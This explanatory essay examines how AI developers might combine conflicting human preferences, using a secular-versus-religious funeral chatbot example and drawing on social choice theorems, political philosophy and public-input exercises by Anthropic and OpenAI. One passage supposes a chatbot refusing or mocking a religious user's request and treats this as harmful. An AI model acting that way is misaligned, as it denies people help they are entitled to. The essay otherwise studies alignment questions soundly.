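A platform can change the strength of these incentives, for instance by changing how it ranks posts. Wang and colleagues prove that, except in a few settings, there is at most one equilibrium in which every model gives every group some weight, and that all the models choose the same mixture in that equilibrium. They call a group excluded if its weight there is below 5%.

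Suppose two funeral chatbots compete for the secular 60% and the religious 40%. With only two groups, the consistency penalty is the same for every mixture, so it has no effect. The religious group's weight in the shared equilibrium is

0.5 − 0.1 · (strength of attention incentive / strength of diversity incentive).

The religious group gets 40% if the two incentives are equally strong, but less than 5% if the attention incentive is more than 4.5 times as strong as the other. More competition helps, because with eleven chatbots the amount subtracted is a tenth as large.

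Wang and colleagues used small open models to calculate equilibria for groups defined by political leaning, world region or personality. Strong attention incentives tended to exclude the smallest groups, while strong consistency incentives excluded the groups that differed most from the others, even large ones. With one version of Qwen3, the weight of people high in neuroticism fell almost to zero, although they were the largest of the five personality groups.

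Exclusion was more common with reasoning models. Where an equilibrium with some weight for every group existed, a group was excluded in 4% to 5% of the incentive settings with two reasoning models, compared with 0.2% to 1.1% with three other models of similar size. These percentages depend on which settings the researchers tried, so they don't measure how likely exclusion is in practice. The researchers calculated the equilibria from a formula rather than having the models reason about whom to serve. In that formula, the choice of base model affects only how strongly the groups' versions contradict each other.

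Stronger diversity incentives largely restored representation. In the main example, a DeepSeek reasoning model gave conscientious people very little weight under many settings without a diversity incentive, and adding one removed most of this exclusion.

Wang and colleagues focus on equilibria in which every model gives every group some weight, arguing that all other equilibria exclude a group by definition. That doesn't follow if models can specialise. The funeral example also has an equilibrium in which one chatbot serves only secular users and the other only religious users, as long as the attention incentive is less than five times as strong as the diversity incentive. Religious users can still get d in this equilibrium if they know which chatbot to ask.

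## Which minority preferences should count, and who decides?

The developer of the funeral chatbot can use the mathematics to calculate what each rule gives the religious 40%, but not to decide whether that group is entitled to anything or what to do about a user who wants the chatbot to talk other people out of religious funerals.

### The case for majority rule

In 1952 the mathematician Kenneth May proved that, with two options, majority rule is the only voting rule that meets three requirements. Every voter counts the same. The rule doesn't favour either option in advance. And if the vote is tied, one person changing their mind is enough to break the tie. A developer who lets 40% overrule 60% must therefore give some people's votes extra weight or favour one answer from the start. (The theorem covers rules that declare a winner or a tie, so it doesn't exclude drawing the answer by lot.)

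Majority rule also overrules as few people as possible, and nobody has to judge whose reasons are better. Its defenders can point out that protecting a minority makes other people worse off. If the religious group could insist on d for everyone, 60% of people would get the answer they rank last.

One defence of majority rule is that people who lose on one question may win on the next. If 60% majorities decide a series of unrelated questions, the average person gets their way six times out of ten. But this defence depends on different people being in the majority each time. If religion determines people's views on funerals, schooling and marriage, someone in a religious minority could lose every time, even though just as many people are satisfied overall.

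### The case for limits

John Stuart Mill warned in *On Liberty* (1859) that a majority can tyrannise through prevailing opinion as well as through law. He argued that even if all but one person agreed, they would have no right to silence the dissenter. The dissenter might be right, and if not, the others would understand their own view better for having to defend it. Mill would allow society to coerce someone only to prevent harm to others. A chatbot that millions of people consult can spread a prevailing opinion efficiently, so his worry applies to it even if no law forces anyone to use it.

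Rawls's argument for basic liberties is separate from his concern for the worst-off. He argued that people who had to agree on rules without knowing their own religion wouldn't accept a rule that lets the majority suppress other faiths, because taking that gamble would mean not taking their own convictions seriously. He therefore held that neither votes nor calculations of total welfare could override freedom of conscience. The US Supreme Court reasoned similarly in 1943, when it ruled that schools could not force the children of Jehovah's Witnesses to salute the flag. Justice Robert Jackson wrote that fundamental rights may not be submitted to a vote.

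These arguments support a right to be left alone more clearly than a right to a particular default. A chatbot that refuses to help with a religious funeral, or mocks the request, comes close to what Mill and Rawls feared. A chatbot that suggests a secular plan first, but helps just as willingly when the user asks for a religious one, does much less damage. A developer could let the majority choose the defaults without letting it choose refusals or insults. Someone would still have to decide what the majority can't choose, and people who disagree about funerals may disagree about that too.

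### What Arrow's theorem excludes

Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, applies two impossibility theorems to training on human feedback. The first is by the economist Kenneth Arrow. It concerns rules that turn any set of individual rankings into one collective ranking of three or more answers, and it shows that no such rule can have all four of these properties:

- If everyone prefers y to y′, so does the collective ranking.
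- The collective order of y and y′ depends only on how people rank those two.
- The collective ranking has no cycles.
- No single person's preferences always prevail.

Arrow's theorem leaves a developer several voting rules that treat every annotator equally, each with a known defect. Borda's rule violates only the second condition, and pairwise majority voting violates only the third. The theorem doesn't show which defect is the least bad. It also doesn't show what Mishra concludes, that no unique voting rule can train a model while treating every annotator equally.

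That choice can determine the result, as Mishra's example shows. In it, 30% of annotators rank three outputs in the order x, y, z, while 45% rank them y, z, x, and 25% rank them z, x, y.

| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Most first choices | y |
| Borda score | y |
| Drop the output with the fewest first choices, then vote again | x |
| Random dictatorship | x 30%, y 45%, z 25% |
| Maximal lottery | x 50%, y 40%, z 10% |

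(Mishra compares the first and third rules but appears to have swapped their results.) Two companies could hire the same annotators, receive the same answers and still train different models by using different voting rules. Mishra therefore recommends that developers publish their voting rule in the model card, the document that describes a model's training and limits. This is good advice even for readers who reject the theorem.

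Lotteries avoid Arrow's conclusion because they don't have to produce a fixed ranking. Random dictatorship adopts the ranking of one randomly chosen person. That ranking has no cycles and respects unanimity, and the chance that it puts y above y′ depends only on how people rank those two. The person drawn dictates the result, but everyone has the same chance of being drawn. A maximal lottery exists even when majority preferences form a cycle.

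Using utilities is another way around Arrow's theorem. Arrow's rules use only rankings, so they must treat tables A and B alike. If the developer can compare utilities between people, ranking answers by average utility satisfies all four conditions. The economist Amartya Sen showed that knowing how strongly each person feels isn't enough without such comparisons, so this approach depends on the comparisons that Robbins questioned.

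### Sen's paradox

The second theorem, which Sen published in 1970, concerns individual rights. Sen proved that no rule can work for every combination of preferences, respect unanimity and also give at least two people the final say over one private matter each.

His example was about who should read a scandalous novel. In a chatbot version, the chatbot can show a satire about religion to a religious woman, to a secular man, or to nobody. She would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it herself than have him read it and be misled. He would most like her to read it, because he thinks it would do her good, and his second choice is to read it himself.

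| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religious woman | nobody reads it | she reads it | he reads it |
| Secular man | she reads it | he reads it | nobody reads it |

If each person may decide about their own reading, her right rules out showing it to her, and his right rules out showing it to nobody. That leaves showing it to him, but both of them would rather she read it. (Mishra's own example, about whether a political party is fascist, doesn't produce this conflict with the rankings as printed. It would if the second annotator ranked the three outputs differently.)

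Neither lotteries nor utilities help this time, because the conditions exclude all three outcomes however strongly the two people feel, leaving no outcomes for a lottery to select. Resolving the conflict requires questioning one of the conditions. The two people's unanimous preference rests on what each wants the *other* to read. A developer who thinks such wishes deserve little weight can show the satire only to him.

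Mishra infers that a model trained on feedback will be misaligned with every user in some respect, and recommends models for narrower groups or tasks. The recommendation fits the example, because two personalised chatbots would respect both people's rights. But the inference is too strong, because Sen proved only that no rule can respect both two people's rights and unanimity for every possible set of preferences. A rule can do both when people care only about their own reading.

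### Which preferences should enter at all?

If a calculation of total welfare includes people's wishes about how others live, those wishes can outweigh what the others want for themselves. Suppose 100 people have the utilities in table A, and the chatbot gives each user the plan that user wants. The 40 religious users gain 40 points in total from getting d instead of a secular plan. But if each of the 60 secular people lost more than two-thirds of a point from knowing that others hold religious funerals, the total would be higher if the chatbot refused to suggest d to anyone.

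Harsanyi, who defended maximising average utility, wanted to exclude antisocial preferences such as sadism, envy and malice. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected more broadly to counting preferences about what other people receive. Excluding all such preferences would prevent the result above, but it would also exclude a parent's wish for a child to be happy and a citizen's wish for an end to racism. Harsanyi's narrower rule keeps those wishes but requires someone to decide whether disapproval of religious funerals is malice or a sincere moral view.

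A majority can also do harm without malice. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll et al., 2024) considers annotators who are asked whether a text is harmful. If most of them don't recognise an antisemitic trope, a majority vote will label it harmless. The paper suggests giving more weight to the people whom such texts affect most, partly because they often know more about the damage. It also mentions giving all the weight in serious disputes to the person who objects most strongly. That would be a powerful protection, but it would let one user who is deeply offended by religion block religious texts for everyone. A veto therefore needs some test of which objections are reasonable.

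People may also want little because they have learned to expect little. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum on preferences that adapt to deprivation. In table B, the religious minority values a secular plan at 0.8. Its members may be happy with one, or they may have given up on getting anything else and would have valued it at 0 if chatbots had ever offered them religious plans. In the second case, their original utilities were those of table A. If the majority also values d at 0.5, as in table A, the policy with the highest average utility changes from never giving d to always giving it.

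AI systems can cause this kind of adaptation themselves. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that if we judge a system only by whether it satisfies expressed preferences, we can't tell whether it is respecting people's choices or shaping what they want. Correcting for adaptation is also risky because a developer could use it to dismiss any preference as not really the user's own. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that there is no obvious way to separate legitimate changes of preference from illegitimate ones.

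Preferences based on false beliefs seem easier to handle. If someone prefers plan B because they wrongly think it is the cheapest, telling them the price helps them get what they want. Researchers have proposed aiming for informed preferences, the ones a person would have if they knew more. But an atheist developer might think that a fully informed person would not want a religious funeral. A more cautious rule would correct mistakes about facts the user would agree are relevant, such as prices and legal requirements, and leave the user's religion alone.

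Finally, a preference counts only if someone asks about it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that a reward trained on the pooled labels of unrepresentative contractors doesn't represent society's preferences. According to Mishra, about half of OpenAI's annotators were from the Philippines and Bangladesh, probably because labour there is cheap. Whoever designs a survey also chooses which groups it records, so a minority can take part and still go unnoticed.

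### Are preferences the wrong target?

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think filtering preferences isn't enough. The dominant approach, which they call "preferentist", treats people as maximising a utility function and alignment as satisfying the preferences of one person or the combined preferences of many. They hold that preferences are useful evidence of what people value, but shouldn't be an AI system's ultimate aim.

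The technical argument for combining preferences comes from another theorem of Harsanyi's. Suppose every person's preferences obey the axioms of expected utility theory, so that a utility function Uᵢ represents them, and suppose the AI system's preferences obey the axioms too. If people share the same beliefs and the system respects their unanimous preferences, its own utility must be a weighted sum:

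U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x).

The theorem does not determine the weights, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also reject its premises. Someone torn between honouring a parent's faith and being honest about their own may have no settled preference between two possible funerals, yet not consider them equally good. In that case, no single utility function describes the person's preferences. The paper argues that a rational AI system doesn't have to maximise one either.

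The argument also applies to what annotators do. Ouyang and colleagues' contractors judged how well an answer followed the user's instructions, not what they would want for themselves. A secular annotator can recognise good advice for a religious user. On this view, the labels are evidence about a standard, such as helpfulness, and part of the 60 to 40 split in the funeral example might disappear if annotators were asked what a good adviser would say. Similarly, most users might say they would enjoy a model that writes copyrighted stories, but still think, all things considered, that it shouldn't write them.

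Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that the people affected by AI systems negotiate standards suited to each system's role, and that the systems follow them. They describe a good assistant as one that doesn't presume to know what the user values, leaves hard choices to the user and avoids harming others. The secular and religious groups might well agree that a funeral adviser should ask about the family's tradition first, even though they would never agree on how to rank a, b, c and d.

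The diagnosis has some support. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, a 2026 review of 94 papers, found that most don't define values and rely heavily on preferences as a stand-in. The remedy is more debatable, because people also disagree about standards. Halpern and colleagues observe that a written list of principles for a model is itself made by combining people's preferences, and that someone must use discretion when the principles conflict. For example, many people may support both "respect the user's beliefs" and "don't repeat falsehoods", but the two can conflict when a user asks whether prayer cures illness.

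Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that where a system hardly affects anyone else, people who disagree can each use their own system. Where it does affect others, developers can follow norms that people *would* agree on. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue, plausibly, that agreeing on norms is easier than agreeing on how to compare everyone's utilities. The appeal to hypothetical agreement is weaker, because somebody has to guess what people would agree to, and in practice that is likely to be the developer. Established roles can also be unfair to minorities, since the norms of a profession often reflect the people who were admitted to it.

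The earlier methods therefore remain relevant under this critique, which changes what people vote on and how much authority the result has. If people rank three proposed standards differently, majority preferences can still form a cycle, a minority can still be outvoted, and voters can still have a motive to exaggerate.

### Fair procedure and social choice

The philosopher Iason Gabriel argued in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020) that the main task is to find principles that people with different beliefs can accept as fair, not to discover the true moral theory and build it into machines. Even someone who had found that theory couldn't expect everyone else to recognise it, and imposing it on them would be a form of domination.

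Gabriel discusses three ways to find such principles. One is to start from what different moral traditions already share, with human rights as the leading candidate. Another is to ask what people would choose if they didn't know their own place in society. The third is to combine people's actual views through voting or deliberation. In the funeral example, human rights would protect religious practice but wouldn't settle which plan the chatbot should show first. Someone who didn't know whether they would be religious would presumably want the chatbot to ask. Voters might favour a secular default.

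The three procedures can thus disagree, and choosing among them is itself a moral decision. Gabriel's view can accommodate this, since people who lose an election often accept that it was fair, but "use a fair procedure" is only part of an answer. A fair procedure may also produce a bad result. *Position* (2026), a workshop paper that opposes aligning AI to aggregated preferences, argues that even coherent and locally legitimate preferences often drive societies towards dysfunction. Someone who accepts this still has to say who may overrule the preferences, and Gabriel's concern about domination applies to whoever is given that power.

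*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) argues for using voting theory to design the feedback procedure. A developer has to decide who gives feedback, in what form, how to combine it and how to use the result in training. Developers make these decisions in standard training too, usually without stating them. Voting theorists have spent decades finding out which rules reward lying or change their result when someone adds a copy of an option, and developers could use those findings instead of rediscovering the problems.

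One proposal is to combine several people's rankings of the same answers using an explicitly chosen voting rule, then train a reward model on the collective ranking. Another is to predict how different kinds of people would judge a new answer and hold a simulated vote among them. The second method could represent absent groups, but its predictions may be least accurate for those groups.

This is a strong argument for choosing a rule openly, but it doesn't settle whether the religious 40% should get d, because theorems show which desirable properties conflict but not which one to give up. Finding the best policy may be easier than choosing the rule. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* proves that, when people's utilities are weighted sums of known features, maximising social welfare is a linear optimisation problem, which computers solve routinely.

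### What developers have asked the public

In 2023 the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to help write principles for a chatbot. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues describe the experiment in *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024). Participants used Polis, an online platform where people propose statements and vote on one another's. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes.

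Polis groups people by how they vote, without using demographic categories, and here it found two groups. The researchers favoured statements that both groups supported. Their score roughly multiplies the groups' rates of agreement, much like a Nash product in which each group has equal weight. A statement supported by 90% of a large group and 50% of a small one scores 0.45. A statement supported by 70% of each group scores 0.49 and ranks higher, although fewer people may support it overall. This protects a minority that Polis identifies as a group, but it would not have protected religious people spread across both groups.

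The researchers merged similar statements and rewrote them as principles. An AI system then used the principles to judge a model's answers during training, a method called constitutional AI. About half of the public's ideas overlapped with Anthropic's own principles. The experimental model trained on the public's principles was about as capable and helpful as one trained on Anthropic's, and it showed less bias on a test covering nine social categories, such as age and disability. In these tests, the researchers didn't ask the outvoted participants whether the model served them any better.

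OpenAI's main exercise in gathering public input concerned its Model Spec, a published document describing how its models should behave. OpenAI released an updated version in February 2025, when it reported pilot studies in which around 1,000 people reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules, and said it wanted much broader public input. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), published that August, reports a survey of more than 1,000 people living in 19 countries. Participants had to read English, a requirement that excludes many of the people whose views are already missing from the data.

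OpenAI compared the participants' views with the Model Spec and found that the two largely agreed. It turned the disagreements into proposed changes, adopted some, deferred others and rejected the rest as wrong in principle or infeasible. It also released the data, so other researchers can combine the same judgments under different rules.

The public therefore advised OpenAI, which kept the final say over every proposal. That is defensible where a majority wants something dangerous, and a binding vote of 1,000 English readers would have had little claim to represent everyone. But OpenAI's final say is in tension with the principle it uses to introduce the exercise, that "no single person or institution should define" ideal AI behaviour for everyone. Broad agreement with the document is also weak evidence that minorities accept it, since average agreement can be high while one group objects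 to a particular rule.

A change to the Model Spec doesn't automatically change a model either. The document guides training and evaluation, but in February 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that its models still had significant room for improvement in following it. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* again listed collective alignment among the kinds of public feedback the company was investing in. Even if a religious user took part in such an exercise and persuaded the other participants, OpenAI would still have to adopt the change and train a model that follows it.
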